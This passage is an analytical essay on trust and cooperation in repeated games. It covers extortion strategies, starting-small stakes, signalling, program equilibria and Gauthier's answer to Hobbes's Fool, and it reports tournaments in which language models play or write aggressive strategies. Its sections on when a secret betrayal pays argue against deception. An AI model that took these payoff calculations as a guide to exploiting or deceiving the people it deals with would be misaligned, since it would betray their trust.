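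An agent can also remember more of its history. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a rule that uses the last three rounds. The paper classes it as a "friendly rival", a strategy that cooperates with copies of itself and doesn't let an opponent finish ahead in the long run. A CAPRI player keeps up mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes an unprovoked defection once, and returns to cooperation when either side cooperates after mutual defection. Otherwise it defects. In the paper's simulations, CAPRI beat other strategies under a wide range of conditions. It still depends on both sides reading the record of moves the same way.

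People seem to favor tolerance when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which software sometimes changed their intended moves. Participants cooperated substantially more when the payoffs allowed cooperation as an equilibrium, and cooperative strategies then earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate against a first defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

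The FORRT replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports that a 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues succeeded. Glynatsi and colleagues, however, report that tit for two tats and its more patient variants do poorly in computer tournaments because they tolerate too many defections. Both results could hold if leniency works well among people who mostly want to cooperate and badly among programs that probe for weaknesses. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that participants used very different strategies and hadn't fully learned how others played, so the best degree of leniency may change as people gain experience.

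### Opponents that betray just enough

Some opponents defect only as often as their victim will put up with. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes the discovery as a way to manipulate and extort opponents. An extortionate player makes its own gain above P a fixed multiple of the other's:

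own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P), where χ is greater than 1.

With χ = 3 and the textbook payoffs, one such player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being betrayed, 7/26 after betraying and 0 after mutual defection. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and its victim 1.91. The victim could defect in every round, but then both would get 1. Whenever the victim raises its own payoff, the extortioner's rises three times as much, so a victim who looks only at its own payoff learns to cooperate.

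A tit-for-tat player does not give in to an extortioner. Its long-run payoff equals its opponent's, and with χ at 3 the two can be equal only at 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner therefore gains nothing, but the tit-for-tat player also gives up the extra 0.91 a round it could have had by submitting. Two extortioners who meet also get 1 each.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin based a reply on this last result. In an evolving population, successful strategies spread and increasingly meet copies of themselves. Extortioners then keep one another's scores down to P, while generous players earn close to R. Stewart and Plotkin found that evolution in large enough populations favors generous strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. When Knight and colleagues added the programs from an earlier Stewart and Plotkin tournament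 to Axelrod's field, a generous strategy of this kind came first, followed in order by Borufsen's program, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of one third, and tit for tat.

But a powerful agent may face one extortioner for a long time, with no evolving population to eliminate it. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) tested this case by pairing people with computer players. When the game was long enough and participants knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may resist less when they know the other side is a machine, since they can't shame it or expect it to relent. Extortioners are also harder to discipline when outscoring the other player earns a bonus (*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when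 higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*). Rival states often have such an incentive, because relative power affects their security.

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) proposes answering extortion with "unbending" strategies. The victim keeps to a fixed policy under which a greedier opponent earns less, so an extortioner that adjusts its play learns to be fair. This fails against an extortioner that doesn't adjust. Demands backed by threats raise the same problem of when to refuse if refusing leaves the agent worse off. An agent also has to notice that it is being extorted, which it can't do from the last move alone, because an occasional defection from an extortioner looks much like an accident. Over many rounds, however, the extortioner's gains keep exceeding the victim's. Borufsen's periodic check also uses the longer record, but it counts defections rather than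 gains.

### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have recently tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against classic strategies. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The models were given the payoffs, the match history and the chance that each round would be the last.

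OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini increased from two copies to three when the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 percent. When the chance was 75 percent, it died out by the third phase. The discount factor was then 0.25, below the 0.5 that mutual cooperation requires in this game, yet gpt-4o-mini cooperated on 96 percent of its moves. Google's gemini-2.5-flash cooperated on 2 percent and ended with 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to a version of tit for tat that opens with defection.

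Forgiveness alone did not have the same effect. In a tournament among three language models, a random player and a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, each match again had a 10 percent chance of ending per round.

| Model | Cooperated after being betrayed | Copies at the start | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 63% | 4 | 5 |
| gpt-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 47% | 4 | 3 |
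| gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | 9% | 4 | 6 |

The most forgiving model gained a copy, so gpt-4o-mini was probably eliminated in the short matches more because it didn't adjust to their length than because it was forgiving. These results come from single tournaments with small, now outdated models. The reproduction rule also magnified small differences. In the tournament with the short matches, the two models averaged 2.21 and 2.17 points per move.

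In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then converted the strategies into programs. He let populations of 12 players evolve until one attitude had taken over, with 500 runs for each condition. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10 percent chance of being switched to its opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, for strategies the models wrote from a plain description of the game.

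| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

If attitude made no difference, the aggressive strategies would take over in a third of the runs from an equal start and in two thirds from an aggressive majority. Without noise, they took over much less often. Noise helped the aggressive strategies in every case, which fits the older finding that reciprocity works less well when players can't tell accidents from betrayals. When Zúñiga Bolívar had the models criticize and rewrite their strategies, the aggressive ones earned more relative to the cooperative ones for all four models.

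Since he assigned the attitudes himself, the experiment tests how well the models can write each kind of strategy, not which kind they would choose. He also used only one set of strategies per model and prompt. He cites another study, with hundreds of agents and a different form of evolution, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

A model's conduct may also depend on how the experimenter describes the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for this before they draw conclusions. Its test design keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the model's assigned persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the record of past moves. Zúñiga Bolívar's results give some support to this concern, since aggressive strategies from all four models did better when he disguised the game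 as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation. When the population started with an aggressive majority and there was no noise, the share of takeovers by Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies rose from 24 to 65 percent.

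## How much should it risk before it trusts the other side?

The rules for answering a betrayal take effect only after the other side has betrayed once, so an agent that opens with cooperation risks that first loss. Whether it should take the risk depends on how likely the other side is to reciprocate, how long the two will deal with each other, and how much harm a betrayal would do.

### The odds that justify a friendly opening

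Suppose two players, A and B, meet for n rounds and don't discount the future. A thinks there is a probability q that B will reciprocate throughout, and otherwise expects B to always defect. A can either cooperate first and then reciprocate, or always defect. A's total payoffs are as follows.

| | The other side reciprocates | The other side always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate first, then reciprocate** | nR | S + (n − 1)P |
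| **Always defect** | T + (n − 1)P | nP |

Against a reciprocator, the friendly opening earns n(R − P) − (T − P) more than constant defection. Against a constant defector, it earns P − S less. If the game is long enough for the first amount to be positive, the friendly opening is at least as good whenever

q ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + n(R − P) − (T − P)].

With the textbook payoffs, the threshold is 1/3 for three rounds and 1/17, or about 6 percent, for ten. For a single round, no value of q is high enough, because defection is dominant.

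If a betrayed player loses 100 instead of 1 (P − S = 100), as might happen to a state that disarms and is then attacked, the threshold over ten rounds is 100/116, or about 86 percent. Even odds would be enough only if the players expected at least 52 rounds. For a state that would not survive the attack, the threshold is even higher.

Opening with cooperation therefore carries little risk if the agent can recover from its losses, but is naive otherwise. If cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of reciprocity is above 6 percent, an agent should cooperate whether that chance is 20 percent or 60, so it barely needs to know the other side. An agent that could lose 100 needs good evidence that the other side will reciprocate, and it has to get that evidence without first risking the 100.

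### Stakes that grow with the record

The players can do this by starting with less at stake. If they play the first of their ten rounds at one hundredth of the usual stakes, a victim of betrayal in that round loses only 1, and the threshold drops from 86 percent to about 5 percent. But this works only against an exploiter that betrays at the first opportunity, because a patient one would cooperate in the first round and betray in the second, when the victim would lose 100.

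In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study how fast the stakes can rise, using the example of a manager and a new worker. In each round, the manager sets the worker's level of responsibility, α, between 0 and 1. If the worker cooperates, each gets α. If the worker betrays, he gets αx, the manager loses αc, and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows x, his gain from betrayal. A worker whose x is at most 1 / (1 − δ) would rather cooperate forever at full stakes than betray. Any other worker will eventually betray.

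A worker who betrays now gets αx. If he waits one round, he gets α for cooperating and then δα′x, where α′ is the next round's level. So he gains nothing by waiting a round as long as

α′ / α ≤ (x − 1) / (δx).

If δ is 0.9 and x is 20, the stakes can rise by at most 5.6 percent a round. At that rate, the manager needs about 85 rounds to go from one hundredth of full responsibility to all of it.

The manager may not have the patience to raise responsibility gradually. If every exploiter betrayed in the first round, the manager would know that any worker who cooperated was not an exploiter, and would want to give him full responsibility immediately. Exploiters who foresaw this would wait until then to betray. Hua and Watson therefore look for equilibria that the manager would never want to change partway through. In these, responsibility still starts low and rises gradually to its maximum,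 and workers with more to gain from betrayal never betray later than those with less.

Some cooperation is possible in this model no matter how rare reliable workers are. If the manager could give only full responsibility or none, there would be no cooperation once reliable workers were rare enough. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, earlier studied partners who are unsure of each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that reliable partners in that situation can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

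People seem to start with small stakes without being taught to. In *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed total at stake. Each player proposed how to split the total between the two rounds, and the computer picked one of the proposals. In an earlier experiment with random splits, pairs had earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. Players who could choose moved toward the same split, and they gained more from it than players who had been assigned it by the computer. One possible reason is that choosing a sensible split signals that a player understands the game and means to cooperate.

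The best split put one third of the stakes in the first round rather than the smallest possible amount, because players reveal very little by cooperating when they have almost nothing to lose. But one third is a poor guide to riskier dealings. In this experiment, a betrayed player lost only what it would have earned if both had defected, so nobody risked ruin in the first round.

### Concessions and costly signals

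Starting small is harder for rivals who can't agree on what the first step should be. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side should begin without an agreement. Under his plan, called graduated reciprocation, a state announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule and invites the other side to respond in kind. It never concedes so much that it can't defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger.

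Osgood wanted the state to keep making concessions for a while even without a response, since a suspicious rival may take the first one for a trick. This patience puts more at risk. Suppose the state loses 1 point with each concession, and winning the other side's cooperation brings a net gain of 20 points. A single concession is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 5 percent. If the state is prepared to make five before giving up, and so may lose 5 points, the chance has to be above 20 percent.

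Small concessions are also weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an exploiter loses little by making them. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a state can cut its military spending, pass up an easy chance to expand or invest in weapons useful mainly for defense. An expansionist state gives up more by doing these things than a peaceful one would.

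Kydd's model has two rounds and two types of state, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) calls benign and hostile. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being betrayed. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from betraying a cooperator. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α.

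Cooperating in the first round reliably signals that a state is benign if benign states are willing to do it and hostile states are not. A hostile state that imitates a benign one gives up α in the first round, whichever type it faces. In return, it has a chance t of gaining 2 in the second round by betraying a trusting partner. So it won't imitate if α is at least 2t. A benign state gains α immediately and 2 later if the other state is also benign, and loses α if the other state is hostile. It will take the risk if t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α, so α can be at most 2t / (1 − 2t) when t is below one half. The table shows how the range between these limits shrinks as trust falls.

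| Chance that the other side is benign (t) | Lowest α that deters imitation | Highest α that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. This is true in the model because there is always a suitable α. But if each state sees only a 10 percent chance that the other is benign, they have to judge the stakes of their first dealings quite precisely, and at 1 percent it is hard to see how they could. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, similarly object that a gesture usually either risks too little to be convincing or is too dangerous to make.

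Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, with the same relative payoffs. The computer made each player benign or hostile and told both the chance that the other was benign. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. When those stakes were low (α = 0.2), benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves. When they were high (α = 2), benign players made nearly 85 percent, but were much less willing to cooperate.

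Initial trust mattered more than Kydd expected. When the chance of a benign partner was one third, 60 to 80 percent of pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Reassurance is probably even harder between governments, which don't know the payoffs and the true odds as the players did.

The main historical test is the end of the Cold War, to which Kydd applied his theory. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It did not, and he resumed testing in 1987. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, which reduced its ability to attack the West. A hostile state would have risked much less by pausing tests than by cutting troops, so the cuts were the better signal.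 But the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to cut its forces, and historians can't know what would have happened without the concessions. The political scientist Richard Bitzinger, writing about Gorbachev and graduated reciprocation in 1994, asked in his title whether arms control had succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them.

### Verification and new identities

Verification reduces the risk by detecting betrayal sooner. If cheating goes unnoticed for m rounds, the victim loses m(P − S) before it responds, and the cheater gets T in each of those rounds. In the ten-round game with the textbook payoffs, the threshold for opening with cooperation rises quickly as detection takes longer.

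| Rounds before the other side notices cheating | Required chance of reciprocity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% |

Some conduct is easy to check. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik gives the example of a business partner's favor, which the recipient can see and which the partner probably wouldn't have done without expecting something in return. Military agreements are harder to verify, partly because an inspector who can count missiles also learns where they are. Verification shows only what the other side has done so far, so an exploiter that is waiting for higher stakes will pass every inspection until it betrays.

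Recording betrayals does little to deter an agent that can discard its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this problem, which is common on the internet, and suggest that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. With the textbook payoffs, an agent that betrays a partner and then changes its name gains 2 more than it would by cooperating. If it then has to cooperate for one round while its next partner defects, it gets 0 in that round instead of 3. Changing names is then worthwhile only if the agent discounts the next round by more than a third.

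These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Welcoming them would be better, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one with dues. Their proof assumes a large population of randomly matched players who have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. One alternative they consider is an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers immediately but keeps out people who stand to gain little from taking part. Another is a free pseudonym that the holder can't replace, which standard encryption could provide.

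An agent that cooperates by default should still offer strangers more cautious terms than proven partners when cheats can easily return under new names. Otherwise, it will keep dealing with the same cheats. The problem is smaller among states, which can seldom change their identity, though a new government may disown its predecessor's promises.

### Reading the other side's program

If an agent could read the other side's decision procedure, it might not need a track record. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are in equilibrium, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of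 Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that they are fragile. If one programmer adds a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, the two no longer match and both defect.

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But when two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this by looking for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit FairBot if its axioms are sound, because sound axioms never yield a proof that a defector cooperates.

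Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each needs a proof about the other and mutual defection also looks consistent. It follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement X is true if there is a proof of X, then the system can prove X itself. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so X is true. The system can establish this from the code of the two programs, so it can prove X. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers used different programming languages and, in many cases, different axioms.

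Barasz and colleagues nevertheless consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 3, when it could have defected and got 5 without any risk of retaliation. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes both tests. An unconditional cooperator fails the second, because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives each program's payoff in a single game.

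| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators. A person with a cold could be in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody would repay it by infecting their friends. Many things could count as unconditional cooperators in this sense, and people rightly take advantage of them.

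The example is less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a person or a state. Most people don't care about a virus's interests, and Barasz and colleagues accept that if someone did care enough, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. PrudentBot's advantage also depends on which programs read its code, because, as they note, a program can reward or punish any feature of another program. PrudentBot would do worse than FairBot against a program that refused to cooperate with exploiters of unconditional cooperators.

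Different designers may also choose different safeguards. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether several programs that cooperate with copies of themselves are compatible with one another. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Another simulates its opponent and copies the result, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

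All of this assumes that each side can read the procedure the other actually uses. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and say the proofs might take impractically long to find. They also warn against applying the results directly to governments or companies. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest some partial equivalents. A country could pass a climate law that takes effect only if other countries pass similar ones, and a blockchain contract could make a payment only if another contract has certain terms. Such commitments may also make conflicts less harmful, but a legislature can repeal its law, and a company can publish one program and run another.

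An agent that reads another's program therefore still has to judge whether that program is the one that will run. Suppose it has read a FairBot, believes with probability q that the FairBot will run, and otherwise expects defection. If it submits a FairBot of its own and commits to running it, it expects qR + (1 − q)S. If it submits a program that always defects, it gets P. Cooperating is therefore better in a single game if q is above (P − S) / (R − S), which is one third with the textbook payoffs and 98 percent if being betrayed means a loss of 100.

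## Why cooperate when a betrayal would go unpunished?

Reciprocity, inspections and small first steps all depend on the victim of a betrayal being able to notice it and respond. Sometimes the victim can't, because the betrayal stays hidden or the victim is too weak to retaliate. An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation then has no reason to keep cooperating.

### The Fool's question

Thomas Hobbes raised the problem in *Leviathan* (1651) through a character called the Fool. The Fool accepts that breaking a covenant may count as injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough that the offender can ignore other people's reproaches and even their power. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) explains that Hobbes's answer was political. A person disposed to break covenants risks discovery and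 exclusion from society, but Hobbes didn't trust that risk to keep people honest, so he wanted a sovereign strong enough to punish those who broke their covenants. States have no sovereign above them, so they need another answer.

The philosopher David Gauthier offered one answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which distinguishes two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always takes the option that is best for itself given what it expects others to do, so it breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer keeps to a mutually beneficial plan with others who are likely to keep to it, even if it could gain by breaking away. Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers do better, because others can often tell the two kinds apart and won't cooperate with straightforward maximizers.

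According to *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993), a constrained maximizer estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if she expects to get more than she would if nobody did. The probability that they will cooperate must exceed the same threshold as for trusting another agent's program, which is one third with the textbook payoffs and 80 percent at the fair between the Emacs and Vi clubs.

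Some critics think this is incoherent, because a player who ranks T above R must by definition prefer to betray. Sugden replies in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that payoffs can describe what a player would choose when deciding alone, without determining what is rational when others are choosing too. He likens constrained maximization to team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do together, rather than what each should do given what it expects of the others. This makes Gauthier's proposal coherent, but whether following it benefits agents depends on how well they can judge one another's dispositions.

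### How visible must a disposition be?

If everyone could read dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate only with one another and do better than straightforward maximizers. If nobody could read dispositions, a straightforward maximizer would do better by pretending to be a constrained one. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

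To find out how good the reading has to be, scale the payoffs so that betraying a cooperator is worth 1 and being betrayed is worth 0. Let u″ be the payoff from mutual cooperation and u′ the payoff from mutual defection. Three probabilities matter:

- r is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
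- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and is exploited.

In all other meetings, both sides defect and get u′.

A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ over mutual defection when she meets and recognizes one of her own kind, and loses u′ when someone exploits her. She therefore expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer does better than u′ only by exploiting a constrained one, and so expects

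u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first amount is larger when

p/q > (1 − u′) / (u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)].

The first term is the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the constrained maximizer's losses to exploiters and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and r is 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. If constrained maximizers recognize one another 90 percent of the time, exploiters must fool them less than 30 percent of the time. The table gives the ratio that p/q must exceed for other payoffs and populations.

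| Payoffs | 10% constrained maximizers | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Textbook payoffs | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Emacs and Vi fair | 41 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Textbook payoffs, but a betrayed player loses 100 | 452 | 52 | 7.6 |

When a betrayal can be ruinous and half the population are exploiters, a constrained maximizer has to spot more than 98 percent of the exploiters. With the payoffs in the first row and a ratio of 5, constrained maximizers also do better only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. If agents copy whatever succeeds, their disposition spreads above that share and dies out below it.

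Gauthier's calculation takes the rest of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument therefore suits a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and that it works only under very demanding assumptions when two rational actors both choose their dispositions. Great powers are closer to the second case, since there are few of them and each adjusts to the others. They may also differ in how well they can hide their intentions. Gauthier's argument gives the least reason for honesty to an agent that deceives its partners easily, because that agent can get the benefits of looking like a constrained maximizer without being one.

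### From a good disposition to a good act

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally toward others who share it, because it brings the best results. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The second step is questionable. Suppose a donor pays the Emacs club on Monday to become disposed to burn its signup sheet on Friday. The payment depends only on the club's disposition on Monday. Taking the money may be rational, but by Friday the club has been paid and gains nothing by burning the sheet. Similarly, an agent whose disposition has already won it a partner's cooperation might do best to drop the disposition and betray the partner.

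Gauthier's defenders can reply that a perceptive partner, unlike this donor, cooperates only with agents it expects to follow through, and that an agent that plans to drop its disposition at the last moment doesn't have it. Agents that would betray such a partner therefore seldom get the chance. But this reply depends on the partner's judgment, so it is weakest for the skilled deceivers who most need a reason to be honest.

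Another problem is that Gauthier asks agents to keep agreements they never made, if they would have made them in an imagined bargain among rational people. Unlike most real promises, an imagined one has brought the agent nothing in return, and an agent would have agreed to almost anything in some imaginable bargain. Gauthier needs to explain why only his bargain should count. He answered that following its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association, but an agent that cares only about its own goals may not want one. Uzan-Milofsky similarly argues that Gauthier's fully rational agents already pursue mutual rather than individual advantage, and that he therefore assumes much of the morality he wants to derive.

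By 1993, she reports, Gauthier had stopped defending the book, though he still thought morality could rest on rational agreement. He also came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. This is a more promising starting point for a cooperative default, but it doesn't answer the Fool, who would rather betray even a partner he trusts.

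Gauthier's argument also seems to give the wrong kind of reason for decency. On his account, cruelty is a mistake about one's own interests, and the victim's suffering matters only because it affects the terms on which others will cooperate. One reply is that Gauthier wanted a reason that would move even someone who doesn't care about the victim, so it had to appeal to something else that person wants. People who do care have a second reason to be decent. Gauthier also expected people to grow fond of their partners in a fair arrangement. That is plausible for people, but perhaps not for every kind of agent, and an agent that never comes to care will keep looking for betrayals it can get away with.

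### Small chances of exposure

A simpler answer to the Fool is that secrets get out. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik concedes that most of the stronger reasons for being nice apply only when others can see what an agent does. He still advises against cheating in secret, since one slip can damage a reputation and deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. He thinks it best to be someone who really wants to help others, and admits that this takes a little faith. He adds that an agent shouldn't go out of its way to hide a decision not to cooperate.

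The risk of exposure alone is often too small to deter a betrayal. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and the textbook payoffs considers one secret betrayal. It gains 2 at once, but if its partner finds out and never cooperates again, its later losses are worth 18. The agent therefore comes out ahead on average if the chance of exposure is below about 11 percent. At 5 percent, for example, the expected loss is 0.9, which is less than the gain of 2.

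Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind FairBot, argues in *Integrity for consequentialists* that people react more strongly to a betrayal they were unlikely to discover. If they catch only one betrayal in twenty rather than one in two, they need a penalty ten times as large to deter it. They also have a tenth as much evidence about how the agent behaves when it is unlikely to be caught, so each discovery counts for nearly ten times as much. And people think cheating when exposure is unlikely is a better guide to someone's real character. If the reaction is ten times as strong, the betrayer's expected loss is the same at either chance of exposure.

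In the example, though, the agent would have to lose 180 for the reaction to be tenfold, and its partner can withdraw cooperation worth only 18. The rest would have to come from others, for instance nine more partners who also stop cooperating. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for an agent with many partners than for one of two isolated rivals.

Christiano follows a rule that doesn't require such estimates. When he considers an action, he pretends that taking it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who takes it. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he weighs what he would lose if the friend had known this in advance and never told him the secret. The rule allows him to break promises, since he counts a broken promise as one disadvantage among others. He says he would probably lie if even refusing to answer would reveal something.

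He supports the rule by listing what shapes people's expectations of him: their past experience with him and with similar people, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their impressions of his character. His choice influences or reflects each of these to some degree. A betrayal would be entirely safe only if it were unconnected to all of them, and he thinks such cases are too rare to be a good guide to ordinary ones. Some of these links count only under his preferred decision theory, in which a choice can matter even where it has no causal effect. He adds that following the rule is easier than calculating when he can safely cheat, and that it makes him a useful partner even without explicit agreements.

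A commenter on the essay objected that an ideal utilitarian would include the effects on trust in each calculation, and that Christiano hadn't shown his rule to be the best shortcut for everyone else. The commenter also argued that people trust those who follow conventional standards of integrity, even if another standard is better. This second point also matters for states and AI systems, because others place little trust in an agent that follows a rule they don't recognize.

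About six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule but had changed his mind about revenge. He had been willing to harm someone who wronged him thinking they would face no consequences, even if the revenge did no direct good. He was now mostly unwilling to do this unless the other person had agreed to the penalty, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

### Victims who cannot retaliate

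If the victim is weak, a betrayal needn't be secret. Let W be the payoff that the stronger side gets in each round after it betrays the weaker one. The grim trigger's condition for cooperation then becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − W).

Let W be the betrayer's payoff in each round after the betrayal. With the textbook payoffs, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if W is 2, and to about 0.95 if W is 2.9. If W is 3 or more, the betrayer gets at least as much in those rounds as it would from cooperating, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Patience then works against the victim, because a patient exploiter gives more weight to future gains.

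Gauthier tried to protect the weak with a rule he called the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. Roughly, agents who want to cooperate may not make others worse off than if they had never interacted, unless they must to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A state couldn't, for example, seize a neighbor's mines and then treat them as its own in negotiations. Uzan-Milofsky explains that Gauthier thought an agreement that starts from an unfair position is unfair throughout, and so unstable.

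But the proviso restrains a strong agent only if it wants the other side's willing cooperation. If a state gets 3 a year from trading with a weak neighbor and 4 from occupying it, the state doesn't need an agreement. Uzan-Milofsky points out that Gauthier tacitly assumes the parties need one another about equally, which is hard to reconcile with real cases. Gauthier's theory offers even less to those who have nothing to trade or can't bargain, such as animals and people not yet born.

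### The argument from ranks of power

A strong agent may still have a selfish reason for restraint if it might one day meet a stronger one. Suppose agents share a rule of treating a weaker agent as well as that agent treated those weaker than itself. An agent that exploits the weak then gives up its own protection from stronger agents.

With the textbook payoffs, an agent that exploits a weaker one gets 5 instead of 3. If a stronger agent later exploits it in turn, it gets 0 instead of 3. Let h be the chance that its restraint makes the difference between these two outcomes. Without discounting, restraint pays if

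h ≥ (T − R) / (R − S),

which is two thirds. For restraint to matter, a stronger agent has to appear, learn how the first agent treated the weak, and follow the rule. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 87 percent.

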